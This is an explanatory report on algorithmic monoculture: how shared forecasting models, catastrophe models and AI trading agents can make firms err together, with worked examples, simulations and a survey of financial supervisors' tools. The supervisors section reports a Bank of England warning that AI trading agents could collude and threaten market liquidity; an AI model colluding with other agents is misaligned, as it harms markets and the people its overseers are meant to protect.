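A retailer has good reason to buy a model that halves its forecast error, even if its competitors buy the same one and their shared manufacturer gains almost nothing. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that such choices can even harm the firms that make them. Most later theory on algorithmic monoculture starts from the paper's model.

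### How a better algorithm can leave both firms worse off

Two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own interviewers or an algorithm that one supplier offers to both. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the two sets of interviewers make independent mistakes. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

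In a simplified example, two firms that use the same, more accurate algorithm can each do worse than if both had used their own interviewers. Suppose one candidate in a large pool is outstanding and the others are ordinary. Interviewers rank the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, and the algorithm does so 80% of the time. When either method misses this person, it puts them far down the list. If both firms use interviewers, the firm that hires first gets the outstanding candidate 60% of the time. The second firm gets them only if the first firm's interviewers missed them and its own did not, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. Each firm is equally likely to go first, so its overall chance is 42%. If both use the algorithm, the first firm succeeds 80% of the time and the second never does, because its list contains the same mistake whenever the first firm misses the candidate.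 Each firm's overall chance is then 40%.

| | Rival uses interviewers | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses interviewers | 42% | 36% |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 56% | 40% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and end up with 40% instead of 42%. If only one firm went back to its interviewers, it would fall to 36%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this with Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows everyone down because all the drivers choose it.

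The outcome depends on how accurate the algorithm is:

| Algorithm's accuracy | What the firms choose | Chance that one of them hires the outstanding candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both use interviewers | 84% |
| 70% | One uses each method | 88% |
| 80% | Both use the algorithm | 80% |
| 90% | Both use the algorithm | 90% |

In this example, both firms adopt the algorithm once its accuracy passes 75%, but unless its accuracy exceeds 84%, they end up worse off than if it did not exist.

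Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that a harmful range of this kind exists, however good the interviewers are, if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list must still be better on average than the second choice on that list. A firm whose rival has hired the top candidate on a shared list then gains more from an independent ranking than from the next name on the shared one. Second, a firm must have better candidates left to choose from when its rival's ranking is less accurate. Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model of ranking errors. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard model, the first condition fails and sharing a ranking does no harm.

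The losses in the paper's own examples are small. With three candidates and normally distributed errors, a shared algorithm can reduce the hires' total value by about 4%. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Larger losses are possible in theory, because a bad hire can do a firm more harm than good.

Later work is mostly reassuring about hiring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a similar market and concludes that the risk to overall welfare does not seem grave. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) finds that results can improve drastically when firms use the algorithm's output strategically instead of just following it. In the example, the firm that hires second could rely on its own interviewers once the other firm has hired the algorithm's first choice. The chance that one of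 the firms hires the outstanding candidate would then be 80% + 20% × 60% = 92%.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the usual comparison is unfair because a shared algorithm could combine all the information that separate ones use. A shared forecast could do the same. Suppose the hundred retailers, whose errors had a typical size of 10 units and a correlation of 0.2, all switched to the average of their hundred forecasts. Their error correlation would rise to 1, but each retailer's typical error would fall to 4.6 units, and the error in the total order would stay the same. Sharing a model is harmful when it replaces other information rather than pooling it.

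The hiring model is less reassuring about supply chains because its two firms bear the loss themselves, which gives them some reason to avoid it. When a hundred retailers share a forecast error, much of the cost falls on the manufacturer, which did not choose the forecasting model.

### When competition rewards difference

In some markets, a firm earns less when it does what its competitors do. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that this should lead firms to make different choices even if they all use AI. Suppose two studios each use AI to design one game. Demand is worth 3 for racing games and 2 for puzzle games, and studios that make the same type split its demand. If both make racing games, each earns 1.5, but either could earn 2 by switching to puzzles.

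If both studios choose at random and make racing games 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing its odds. They then serve demand worth 3.6 on average, but would serve 3.8 if both made racing games only 60% of the time. They produce too little variety because a studio that makes a second racing game ignores the sales it takes from the first. Raghavan proves that this pattern holds throughout his model. More competitors lead to more variety, though never more than would be best for everyone, and the loss is at most half of the achievable value.

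In a test of this idea, six small language models played Scattergories, a word game in which players name, say, a fish beginning with S. Players who gave the same answer shared the point. Playing alone, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 68%. But Phi did better when there were many opponents, because it could produce a wider range of valid answers. A supplier could therefore win customers with a model that scores worse on standard tests.

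The pressure to differ from other firms should be strongest among investment funds, because a fund that buys what others have already bought pays a higher price. It is much weaker among retailers in different towns, which lose no customers by making the same forecasting error. Even for funds, the pressure may fade in a crisis, when selling early can be more profitable than investing differently from others.

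### Cost, reputation and diversification

A forecasting model is expensive to build but cheap to copy. Suppose one costs $100 million to develop. A supplier with ten customers has to charge each of them $10 million to recover the cost, while a supplier with a thousand customers can charge $100,000. With any similar cost structure, the largest supplier can offer the lowest price or spend the most on improvements. Few firms could justify the cost of building their own model just so that its errors differ from those of other firms' models.

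Managers may also copy one another to protect their reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, show that this concern can lead a manager to follow other managers' investments and ignore good private information. In their explanation, able managers tend to agree because they each have some accurate information, so employers treat agreement as a sign of ability. Employers are therefore more likely to blame bad luck than incompetence when a manager makes the same mistake as everyone else. Ottaviani and Sørensen, in *Herd Behavior and Investment: Comment*, later showed that managers would copy one another in this model even if able managers were no more likely to agree, except in degenerate cases.

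Suppose a manager believes there is a 70% chance that the crowd is wrong. Being right adds 1 to the value of the manager's career, being wrong with the crowd subtracts 1, and being wrong alone subtracts 5. Going against the crowd is worth 0.7 × 1 - 0.3 × 5 = -0.8 on average, and following it is worth 0.3 × 1 - 0.7 × 1 = -0.4, so the manager follows the crowd. An employer could change this by making being right alone worth more than about 1.6.

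The same reasoning applies to choosing software, though this is an inference from the theory, which is about investments and does not mention software. After a bad forecast, a planning director who bought from the market leader can point out that every competitor had the same forecast, while a director who picked an obscure supplier has to explain that choice.

Firms can become more alike even when they act prudently. *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises* (Wagner, 2010) shows that diversification lowers each bank's risk of failure but makes banks more likely to fail together. Suppose two banks each hold $100 million of loans and fail if they lose more than $18 million. One lends only to farms and the other only to hotels. On $100 million of loans, each industry independently causes a loss of $30 million with a probability of 5%, $10 million with a probability of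 15%, and nothing otherwise. Each bank then fails 5% of the time, and both fail 0.25% of the time. If both banks instead split their loans equally between the two industries, each fails only 1.75% of the time, but they always fail together, so the probability that both fail rises from 0.25% to 1.75%.

If the banks swap half their loans, each loses the average of what the two would have lost separately. They survive a disaster in one industry as long as the other has no losses, so each bank's risk of failure falls to 1.75%. But they now hold the same loans and always fail together, so the risk of losing both banks rises sevenfold. If a double failure does enough extra damage, for instance because no healthy bank is left to take over the loans, full diversification is no longer best for society.

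A fund that averages forecasts from three suppliers is safer than one that relies on a single supplier. But if every fund averages the same three forecasts, they all act on the same number.

### A tipping point in the use of AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) combines several of these pressures in a model of investment funds that choose between AI and human judgment. AI becomes more attractive as more funds use it, partly because standing apart carries career risk. Another reason is that AI predictions become partly self-fulfilling when many funds trade on them, which makes AI look more accurate than it is.

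This can create a tipping point. If 30% of funds use AI but the benefits at that level cover the costs of switching for only 25%, use falls back. If 50% use it and the benefits at that level cover the costs for 60%, more funds switch, which attracts still more. When the career risk of standing apart passes a critical level, use can no longer settle at a low level, and the share of funds using AI jumps. Meng and Chen also assume that people lose skills they do not use, which makes it hard for funds to go back. In their simulation, the move towards AI takes about 8 years and the return more than 15, though the share of funds using AI rose only from 10% to about 40%.

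The estimate of larger losses in a crisis comes from a formula like the one for forced selling. Losses in the worst few percent of outcomes grow by a factor of 1/(1 - r), where

r = share of funds using AI × similarity of their signals × feedback from prices to real values / price impact

The feedback term is included because a lower share price can hurt the company itself, for example by making it harder to borrow. Meng and Chen put r between 0.15 and 0.35, so the factor lies between 1.18 and 1.54, which is the source of the figure of 18 to 54% larger tail losses. They did not compare losses in actual crashes between funds that used AI and funds that did not.

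The inputs to this formula are uncertain. Meng and Chen estimate the first three terms at 0.70, 0.60 and 0.28, which multiply to about 0.12. Their range for r would then require a price impact between 0.34 and 0.78, and with a price impact of 1 the extra loss would be only 13%. The role of price impact is also odd, because r rises as price impact falls, whereas the feedback in a forced sale is stronger when trades move prices more. Meng and Chen call this fall an erosion of market depth, but by their own definition lower price impact means a deeper market.

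The evidence comes from the quarterly reports of US shareholdings that large investment managers file with the regulator. The data cover 99.5 million holdings by 10,957 managers from 2013 to 2024. The similarity score for two portfolios runs from 0, for no shares in common, to 1, for identical proportions. Among managers with at least $500 million, average similarity rose from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 between then and the end of 2022. The average overlap between managers' ten largest holdings rose from 38% to 52%.

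Holdings became more alike, but the data do not show that AI was the cause. The reports do not record which managers use AI, so Meng and Chen relied on how often company filings mention it. "Artificial intelligence" appeared in 196 filings in 2013 and in at least 10,000 a year from 2021. Index funds and the largest technology companies also grew over the same period, and both would make portfolios more similar. Meng and Chen inferred the 70% share of AI users from the rise in similarity, not from a count of users.

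Meng and Chen tried to isolate the effect of AI with an instrumental variable, which multiplies the share of a manager's early portfolio in the 50 most widely held stocks by the average similarity among other managers. But a manager who already owned popular stocks would come to resemble others whenever those stocks grew, with or without AI. Some of their checks count against this explanation. The instrument still worked among managers with no index-tracking holdings, and substituting words such as "blockchain" for AI terms produced no significant result. Meng and Chen call the causal evidence "suggestive" and point out that an unexpected outage at an AI supplier would be a better test, because it would take AI away from some funds for reasons unrelated to their investments.

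### One hurricane model, many insurers

Many insurers, for example, rely on the same few models to estimate hurricane losses. Severe hurricanes are too rare in any one place for insurers to estimate losses from past claims alone, so they use catastrophe models, which simulate thousands of possible storms and the damage to insured buildings. In 2011, the main commercial models of US hurricanes came from three firms: RMS, AIR Worldwide and EQECAT. Reinsurers, which insure insurance companies, also used these models, as did the rating agencies that assess both insurers and reinsurers.

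Firms that used RMS's model had already shared an error. The version in use before Hurricane Ike in 2008 had underestimated the risk, according to an insurance agents' representative quoted in IA Magazine's *Model Mayhem*. In February 2011, RMS released version 11, which predicted much more wind damage inland. The industry-wide loss expected to be exceeded only once in a hundred years rose by around 50%, according to *The impact of RMS v11 on ILS* (Nakada, 2011). Leader's Edge (2011) reported that the broker Marsh expected most clients' estimates to rise by 20 to 100%, with extreme cases ranging from a 50% fall to a 300% rise.

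Every insurer that adopted the update would see its estimated risk change on the same day, even though no storm had hit and no building had changed. If an insurer holds capital in proportion to its estimated hundred-year loss and that estimate rises by 50%, it has to raise 50% more capital, cut its exposure by a third or buy more reinsurance. Reinsurers using the same model would want to charge more at the same time.

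The response was slower and smaller than many had expected. Insurers appeared to be in no rush to adopt the new version, according to Insurance Journal's *P/C Insurers Cautious About Adopting New RMS Hurricane Model* (2011). The following January, when many reinsurance contracts came up for renewal, the update "wasn't the driving factor that many people thought it would be", the president of an industry institute said in PropertyCasualty360's *RMS Version 11.0 Impact on Jan. 1 Renewal Rates Noticeable* (2012). These are industry impressions, and nobody seems to have measured how many insurers changed their prices or exposure because of the model.

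Advance notice probably helped. RMS said in *Why RMS Revised Its Hurricane Model* (PropertyCasualty360, 2011) that it had told customers for several months which way the estimates would move. Many reinsurers had used early figures to reassess their prices before the release, according to a briefing by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. Regulators also slowed the process. Louisiana's insurance commissioner and his actuaries closely questioned RMS about a 50% rise in average annual losses before RMS had filed the model for use in the state (Louisiana Property and Casualty Insurance Commission minutes, 2011).

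Customers could also turn to another supplier. In a presentation, Guy Carpenter (2012) noted that RMS's competitors were using the disruption to their advantage, and quoted AIR's chief executive as saying that a robust model should not need dramatic updates. But AIR's 2010 update had changed estimates of average annual losses for Guy Carpenter's clients by between -21% and +62%. An insurer that switched suppliers could therefore avoid RMS's update but was still exposed to later updates from its new supplier.

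### Outages and silent updates

An outage, unlike a shared forecasting error, leaves firms with no forecast. The effect depends on how their software responds, which might be to repeat the last order, order nothing or hand the decision to a person. Two firms whose models never make the same mistake can still lose both models at once if the models' suppliers rent computers from the same cloud company.

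The table uses the same hundred retailers as before. Each sells 100 units a month and orders enough to cover a two-month lead time. All of them use the same model and have enough stock to keep selling throughout.

| Event | Total orders in the first month | Total orders in the second month |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts are 5 units too high for one month | 11,000 | 9,000 |
| An update raises all forecasts by 5 units permanently | 11,000 | 10,000 |
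| One-month outage, software orders nothing | 0 | 20,000 |
| One-month outage, software repeats the last order | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The outage causes either the largest swing in the table or none, depending on a setting that few buyers would think to ask about. The setting that causes the swing is plausible. In Amar's simulated supply chain, a software fault recorded an order of zero whenever a model returned no answer. In a financial market, an outage can do harm by removing buyers, as happened in the flash crash of 2010 when trading firms switched off their systems.

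An update can cause a swing in orders even if it improves the model. If the old forecasts were 5 units too low, the retailers are right to raise their stock, but the manufacturer still receives 1,000 extra orders in one month. Orders jump more when the model's supplier corrects a larger error shared by its customers.

When RMS changed its model, insurers knew that this was why its estimates had changed. They could wait, question the result or compare it with a competitor's. But a company that runs an AI model on its own computers can replace it without its customers having to install anything. If the company didn't announce the change, each retailer would see only that its forecast had risen from 100 units to 105, which looks like an ordinary change in demand. The update could affect a hundred firms' orders before any of them had reason to look for a common cause, whereas an outage is obvious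 within minutes.

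## Which changes reduce the swings

Firms that want to avoid making the same errors at the same time can use different forecasting models, give their control rules different settings, or act at different times. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) compared these options in a simulated stock market. Spreading clients over more models made almost no difference to market-wide falls, while varying the settings of automatic risk rules halved the tail loss. The first result depends on how the simulated agents make decisions, and it probably does not hold for retailers that order inventory.

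### A market of AI advisers

Kohli's simulation has thousands of clients, each with an AI agent that manages a portfolio drawn from 20 shares. Together the agents hold 5% of the market. The underlying daily returns come from 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022. One AI provider serves 80% of the clients, in line with a measure of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. An agent's opinion of a share combines a part common to all providers, a part specific to its provider, a part specific to the client, and a tendency to expect recent returns to continue.

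Automatic risk rules then adjust the portfolios every day. Half of the agents cut their holdings when volatility exceeds a target, and 30% halve them when a client's portfolio has fallen 15% from its peak. The agents trade at once, and their sales lower prices. The price drop grows with the square root of the amount sold, a pattern researchers have found in real markets, so selling four times as much lowers the price only twice as far. Sales also lower prices more when volatility is higher, and the effect fades as new buyers arrive.

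Kohli calculates how far the agents' own trades move the market index over each five-day period, excluding the effect of news. The tail loss is the fall exceeded in only the worst 1% of these periods. In one set of runs, it was 1.95% (195 basis points).

Kohli then changed one feature at a time and reran the market with the same news and clients, so that luck affected both versions equally. The table gives 95% margins of error in brackets. Its last column shows the effect on clients' annual returns, after trading costs and an allowance for risk.

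| Change | Change in tail loss | Effect on clients (basis points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal AI providers | 0% (±5) | +3 (±22) |
| More personal opinions | +6% (±3) | +41 (±13) |
| Random noise added to opinions | +12% (±4) | -226 (±26) |
| Trades spread over five days | -24% (±6) | +40 (±13) |
| Trading cap | -35% (±4) | 0 (±21) |
| Varied settings for the risk rules | -52% (±6) | -2 (±28) |
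| Slower trades, cap and varied settings together | -63% (±4) | +36 (±34) |

When the agents' combined trades pass 20% of a normal day's volume, the cap limits them to 10%. Used alone, the cap restricted trading on 15% of days, but with the other changes it did so on fewer than 1%, because they had already spread out the sales. A stricter cap used alone lowered the tail loss by 59%, but it restricted trading on more than half of all days.

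### Why more models and random noise did not help

Having more providers made the agents' opinions more independent. By Kohli's formula, the opinions are equivalent to those of about 2.0 independent investors at current market shares and about 3.1 with ten providers of equal size. But an agent that favours one stock usually buys it by selling others, which takes little money out of the market. The market-wide falls came mainly from the risk rules, which were the same for every provider's agents.

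The result is therefore partly built into the design. In Kohli's market, changing the provider can alter an agent's opinions but never its response to volatility or losses. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, the LLMs' answers determined when agents sold, and mixing three models reduced the fall after a large outside sale. Using different models is likely to help more when their outputs determine how much risk to cut.

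More personal advice slightly raised the tail loss, which Kohli attributes to the square-root pattern. For example, crowded opinions might leave share A with 9 units of recent buying that the market has not yet absorbed, and share B with 9 units of selling. A's price is then up by 3 and B's is down by 3, so the index has not moved. If the risk rules now sell 4 units of each, A is up by only √5 ≈ 2.2 and B is down by √13 ≈ 3.6, so the index falls by 0.7. Without the crowding, the same sales would have lowered the index by √4 = 2. When Kohli made impact proportional to sales instead, crowding appeared to help less, as this explanation predicts, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance.

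Independent random noise makes agents differ, but it largely cancels out across thousands of clients and leaves the shared opinion in place. Each client still pays to trade on its own noise. When the noise was twice as large as the original variation in opinions, agents turned over their portfolios about 11 times a year instead of once, which left clients 2.26% a year worse off. The tail loss rose by 12%, though smaller amounts of noise had no clear effect on it.

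### Which change suits which risk rule

The most effective change depended on the risk rule. When every agent had a volatility target, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65% and spreading trades over five days cut it by 19%. When every agent had a loss limit, spreading trades cut it by 34%, while varying the settings cut it by only 8%, which could be chance.

When agents sell in response to volatility, giving them different limits reduces the swings more than slowing their trading does. If all agents start selling when volatility reaches 20%, they all sell on the same day. If their limits range from 15% to 25%, some sell earlier and others later or not at all. Slower trading helps less because the volatility comes mostly from news, so all the agents still get the signal to sell at the same time. With loss limits, slower trading helps more. Clients already reach a 15% loss at different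 times because some hold far more of their money in shares than others. But each then halves its holdings, and spreading that large sale over several days gives buyers time to arrive before the falling price pushes other clients past their limits.

Kohli's simplified theory predicted the opposite pairing, so a supervisor could not safely choose a remedy from theory alone. The advantage of varied settings in the main test also reflects the assumption that more agents use volatility targets than loss limits.

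Kohli also compared the AI agents with an older kind of automated adviser, which uses the same opinions but reviews each client once a month on staggered dates. The agents' tail loss was 1.5 to 1.9 times as large as the older adviser's, although the estimates are imprecise.

Splitting each sale into smaller orders no longer prevented crashes in Wang and Saxena's market once there were 400 agents. Freezing the agents' new orders for ten minutes after a sharp fall worked better. With 400 agents, it reduced the average drop after a fake headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. But the agents' ordinary trades also triggered the freeze in calm markets, 0.6 times an hour for DeepSeek and 2.4 times for Gemini. Stopping the agents from selling did not hurt their owners, even when the bad news was genuine. When such news lowered the share's value by 8%, uncontrolled agents pushed the price roughly another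 10% below its new value, and their owners ended up 4 to 6 percentage points behind investors who had kept their shares.

### When one provider's model fails

Model variety helps when a single provider makes a mistake. Kohli simulated a five-day error, such as a corrupted data feed, that made agents too pessimistic, and measured how far the index fell compared with the same market without the error.

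| Agents affected | Largest fall in the index (basis points) |
|---|---|
| Customers of a provider with 80% of agents | 105 |
| Customers of a provider with 40% of agents | 67 |
| Customers of a provider with 10% of agents | 19 |
| All agents, at current market shares | 122 |
| All agents, with ten equal providers | 128 |

With ten equal providers, each failure causes a fall of 19 basis points, compared with 105 when the dominant provider fails now. But there are more providers that can fail, and if each fails as often as the dominant one does, there will be ten small falls for every large one that the concentrated market has. Replacing rare large falls with frequent small ones is worthwhile if large falls do disproportionate harm, for instance by triggering other investors' loss limits.

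When the same misleading news reached every provider's model, the number of providers made no difference. Combining slower trades, varied settings and a cap still reduced the fall from 122 basis points to 64.

Insurance may benefit more from varied models, because insurers use them directly to decide how much risk to accept. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2019) found that defaults and unpaid claims became more common, and profits lower, when insurers relied on too few catastrophe models. Reinsurance reduced the problem but did not remove it. Real insurers have been moving towards less variety. In a Bermuda survey that the paper cites, the share of insurers relying on a single supplier's model rose from 39% in 2011 to 59% in 2017, and the share using all three major suppliers fell from 21% to none.

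### Replays of past crashes

Kohli also replayed the real returns of the 20 companies in seven periods of falling prices, with agents holding 10% of the market. The table shows five of these periods. A negative number means the agents reduced the total fall.

| Period | Fall from peak to trough without agents | Change due to agents (basis points) | Change with the combined remedies (basis points) |
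|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 25.3% | +253 | +67 |
| 2008 | 67.8% | -148 | -111 |
| 2011 | 18.8% | +178 | +31 |
| 2020 | 39.7% | +858 | +252 |
| 2022 | 17.8% | -15 | -15 |

The agents did the most harm in the fast crash of 2020, when they deepened the market's fall from about 40% to 48%. In the slower decline of 2008, they sold early, which at one point lowered prices by about 6%, and bought back before the market reached its lowest point. A supervisor who looked only at ordinary volatility would miss the danger, because in a ten-year simulation annual volatility was 19.5% without agents and 19.7% when they held 15% of the market.

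Provider concentration was an equally poor guide to tail loss. Kohli generated 240 markets with random settings and used the first half of each to predict its tail loss in the second half. In the markets kept aside for testing, an index based on market volatility, price impact and the size of swings in agents' total trades explained 56% of the variation in tail loss, while provider concentration explained none. The index needs only the agents' total trades, which platforms could add up without revealing any one client's trades.

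The evidence comes from a single independent researcher, and the agents follow fixed rules instead of using LLMs. All 20 shares are in large companies, and no simulated traders anticipate the agents' sales. Kohli could not check the results against real trades by AI advisers, because such data do not yet exist on a useful scale. The size of the tail loss is uncertain even within the model, since the same baseline gave 141 basis points in one set of runs and 195 in another. The relative improvement is more reliable, as the combined remedies cut the tail loss by 59 to 70% under 14 alternative assumptions, though under some of these the gain for clients disappeared.

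### Training models that fail on different cases

If models trained on the same dataset make the same mistakes, buying from more suppliers will not help much. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, ask whether a developer with one dataset can train several models that are each accurate but rarely all wrong about the same case. They study yes/no predictions, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan. Their benchmark is a set of models trained on separate data. If each of three such models has a 10% chance of being wrong about a particular borrower, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%.

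Models trained on the same dataset can all fail on cases missing from it. Suppose one borrower in a thousand belongs to an unusual group that does repay, and the dataset contains a thousand borrowers. There is a 37% chance that it contains nobody from this group, and then every model trained on it may reject them. Reducing that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data, and reducing it to 0.1% takes about 6.9 times as much. Cohen and colleagues prove that, for some problems, keeping the chance of joint failure below γ requires an amount of data that grows in proportion to the logarithm of 1/γ, whatever the training method.

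Other errors come from random choices made during training, such as a neural network's starting values, and here retraining on the same data can help. The proof requires a stable training method. With the same random choices but a fresh dataset, it must give the same answer about a case with a probability of at least 1 - r. If a single model is wrong about that case with probability q, which must be below a half, then for most datasets

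Chance that all k models are wrong ≤ (2q + √r)^k

With q = 5% and r = 1%, the limit for three models is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and it holds for at least 90% of datasets. But this stability requires a lot of data, so a developer who needs only a few models would do better to give each model its own dataset.

Splitting a fixed dataset makes each model less accurate, but it can still be worthwhile. For the hardest problems of a standard type, two models trained on separate halves are wrong at the same time less often than one model trained on all the data is wrong. Retailers that train models on their own sales already split the data this way.

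A shared base model can undo this benefit. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of a flaw that makes every system built on it wrong about a certain case, and the systems are otherwise right. Three firms that use the same base have a 10% chance of all being wrong about that case, compared with 0.1% if each used a separate base with an independent 10% chance of such a flaw.

These results do not show how much using separate data would reduce the correlation between errors in sales forecasts. A sales forecast can be slightly or badly wrong, and a manufacturer can suffer when 60 of its 100 retailers order too much, even if the other 40 do not.

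### What might work for orders

No published study appears to have compared varied models, rules and timing among retailers that share a manufacturer. Kohli's finding about models probably does not apply to orders, because they lack the offset that protected the share index. An agent that overrates one share usually has to sell another to buy it, but a retailer that overestimates its sales orders more. In the earlier calculation for a hundred retailers with identical sales, making the models' errors independent roughly halved the bullwhip ratio, while varying the length of the retailers' averages hardly changed it. For orders, varied models may therefore matter more than varied rules. Orders do have an offset when the error is about which products will sell. If all the retailers expect too much demand for strawberry ice cream and too little for vanilla, the manufacturer's total orders hardly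 change, although its production schedule does.

Buying a different model does not guarantee different orders. Amar tested models from three companies, and all of them ordered in bursts, even though most of the agents' messages shared information such as orders, stock or forecasts. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) examines supply chains that mix different kinds of LLM agents, but it mixes them within a chain, not among many retailers with one supplier.

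Chen and Gavirneni (2007) tested staggered ordering in *Simulation of Scheduled Ordering Policies in Distribution Supply Chains*. They simulated a supplier whose two to five retailers took turns ordering freely and, between turns, received fixed shipments equal to their average sales. The schedule lowered the supply chain's total cost in 64% of 6,400 cases, and it worked best when the retailers' sales moved together. In one example, the supplier's saving rose from 4% with unrelated sales to 67% with identical sales.

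For example, suppose five retailers have identical weekly sales with a standard deviation of 20 units. If all five reorder each week what they sold, their total order has a standard deviation of 100 units. If they take turns, only one retailer adjusts its order each week, to make up for five weeks of unexpected sales, and the standard deviation of the total is √5 × 20, or about 45 units. If the retailers' sales are unrelated, it is about 45 units whether or not they take turns.

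Waiting helps much less if all the retailers wait for the same week. When they could order freely only in the same week of each cycle, total costs fell in just 20% of Chen and Gavirneni's cases, mostly those where the supplier had unlimited capacity. They also report that Cachon (1999), in *Managing Supply Chain Demand Variability with Scheduled Ordering Policies*, found lower stock and backlog costs when retailers that ordered infrequently took turns instead of ordering together. *A Critical Note on Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (2025) disputes the older claim that batched orders must vary more than demand when they move together, so bunching may not always cause a bullwhip effect.

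Smoother orders can raise total costs. *Order Volatility and Supply Chain Costs* (Chen and Samroengraja, 2004) compares staggered ordering, in which retailers take turns, with a rule under which each retailer orders a fixed batch when its stock runs low. Staggering often made the factory's orders much steadier, but in many examples the total cost was higher because a retailer that has to wait its turn needs more stock to cover the wait. However, the paper assumes that retailers' sales are unrelated, so it leaves out the shared swings that staggering reduces most.

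Other remedies from Kohli's market have close equivalents in ordering. Spreading a trade over five days resembles adjusting orders gradually, which reduced the bullwhip ratio more than independent errors did in the earlier example. A trading cap resembles the spending limits researchers have used to stop LLM agents from over-ordering in a panic, as Joo and colleagues note.

Software suppliers could also stagger their updates. In the earlier example, an update that permanently raised a hundred retailers' forecasts by 5 units added 1,000 units to one month's orders. If the supplier updated 20 retailers a month, those extra orders would be spread over five months at 200 units a month, which a manufacturer could more easily produce without a new production line. The last retailers would wait four months for a better forecast, but if the update was faulty, the supplier could discover this while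 80 retailers were still using the old version.

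## What financial supervisors are doing

In Kohli's simulated market, the changes that most reduced the swings cost clients almost nothing. But a single adviser has little reason to make them, because most of the benefit goes to the rest of the market. Financial supervisors can require many firms to change at once. They can also collect information that competitors would never show each other, and so far they have mostly done that.

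### What worries them

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) brings together central banks, regulators and finance ministries from the largest economies. Its 2024 report on AI identified four main risks: dependence on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and poor models and data. A second report, in October 2025, covered how to monitor these risks and found that authorities were still at an early stage in doing so. In June 2026 the FSB began consulting on sound practices for adopting AI, but its standards are not binding until national authorities turn them into rules.

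The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus*, published in April 2025, warns that common weaknesses in widely used models could lead many firms to misjudge the same risks and misprice credit. For example, if every bank's model underestimated how many restaurants would default, all the banks would lend to restaurants too cheaply and take their losses in the same year, even without any sudden selling. The Bank is also concerned that firms using AI to trade might unintentionally act together in ways that make markets less stable. Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, has since warned that trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*.

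Officials have focused mostly on other risks in 2026. Andrew Bailey, who heads both the Bank and the FSB, told the G20 in August that the risks of frontier AI will cross national borders (Fitzgerald, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*, 2026), and he spoke mainly about cyberattacks and a possible fall in the value of AI investments. Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, also put cyberattacks first in a speech at a European Central Bank forum (Breeden, *Agents of change*, 2026). DIGIT reports that 57% of UK financial firms in the 2026 survey rated the current risk of large-scale AI-related cyber threats as high or severe. These priorities are reasonable while few firms let AI trade, but they mean that much of the new work on AI deals with attacks and outages rather than shared errors.

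| Tool | What it acts on | Status | Would it detect firms behaving alike? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys and supplier registers | Knowledge of who uses which supplier | In force | Only that they share a supplier |
| Rules for critical suppliers | Outages | In force in the EU; UK rules exist, but no supplier was designated by April 2026 | No |
| Model-risk rules | One firm's errors | In force for UK banks | No |
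| System-wide stress tests | Joint reactions | In use for firms; still research for AI agents | Yes |
| Circuit breakers | The feedback loop | In force on many exchanges; an AI version is only an idea | No |

### Surveys, registers and rules for suppliers

A survey can find shared models only if firms know what they have bought. In the UK survey, 24% of firms said they understood their outside suppliers' AI systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances about security, according to 凤凰网. Suppose ten banks buy credit software from one company and ten from another, and both companies use the same base model. The survey would show two suppliers, and the banks might not know they all relied on one model.

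The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, including important subcontractors, and to give it to supervisors. If two software suppliers paid the same AI developer, the register could list that developer as a subcontractor of both. An open model that both suppliers had downloaded for free might not appear, because nobody signed a contract for it. The register also doesn't include the models' predictions, so supervisors can't use it to check whether the models made the same mistakes.

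European supervisors used these registers to draw up their first list of critical suppliers in November 2025. It contained 19 companies, including the large cloud providers but no specialist developer of language models. Supervisors can inspect these companies and fine those that do not cooperate. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) still lists heavy reliance on a small group of outside providers as one of the risks that AI amplifies.

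In the UK, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical. Parliament's Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026. In April the Treasury had not designated any, and officials were still gathering evidence, according to the Bank of England's reply to the committee (Breeden, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, 2026). An AI supplier could qualify, according to the reply, if the failure or disruption of its service would threaten financial stability. That test is not well suited to a model that keeps running but gives every client the same bad forecast.

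Breeden also asks whether important firms should have completely separate backup systems, or whether one bank should be able to take over another's basic services, as Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme allows. Either would help in an outage. But if every fund backed up its trading model with the same simple rule, an outage would immediately make the funds behave more alike.

### Models checked one firm at a time

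Model-risk rules require a bank to know which models it relies on, have them tested by people who did not build them, and keep checking them while they are in use. The Bank of England issued its model-risk principles for banks in 2023, and they apply to any kind of model. In later meetings with banks' chief risk officers, its supervisors discussed AI problems such as overfitting, in which a model learns chance features of past data as if they were real patterns.

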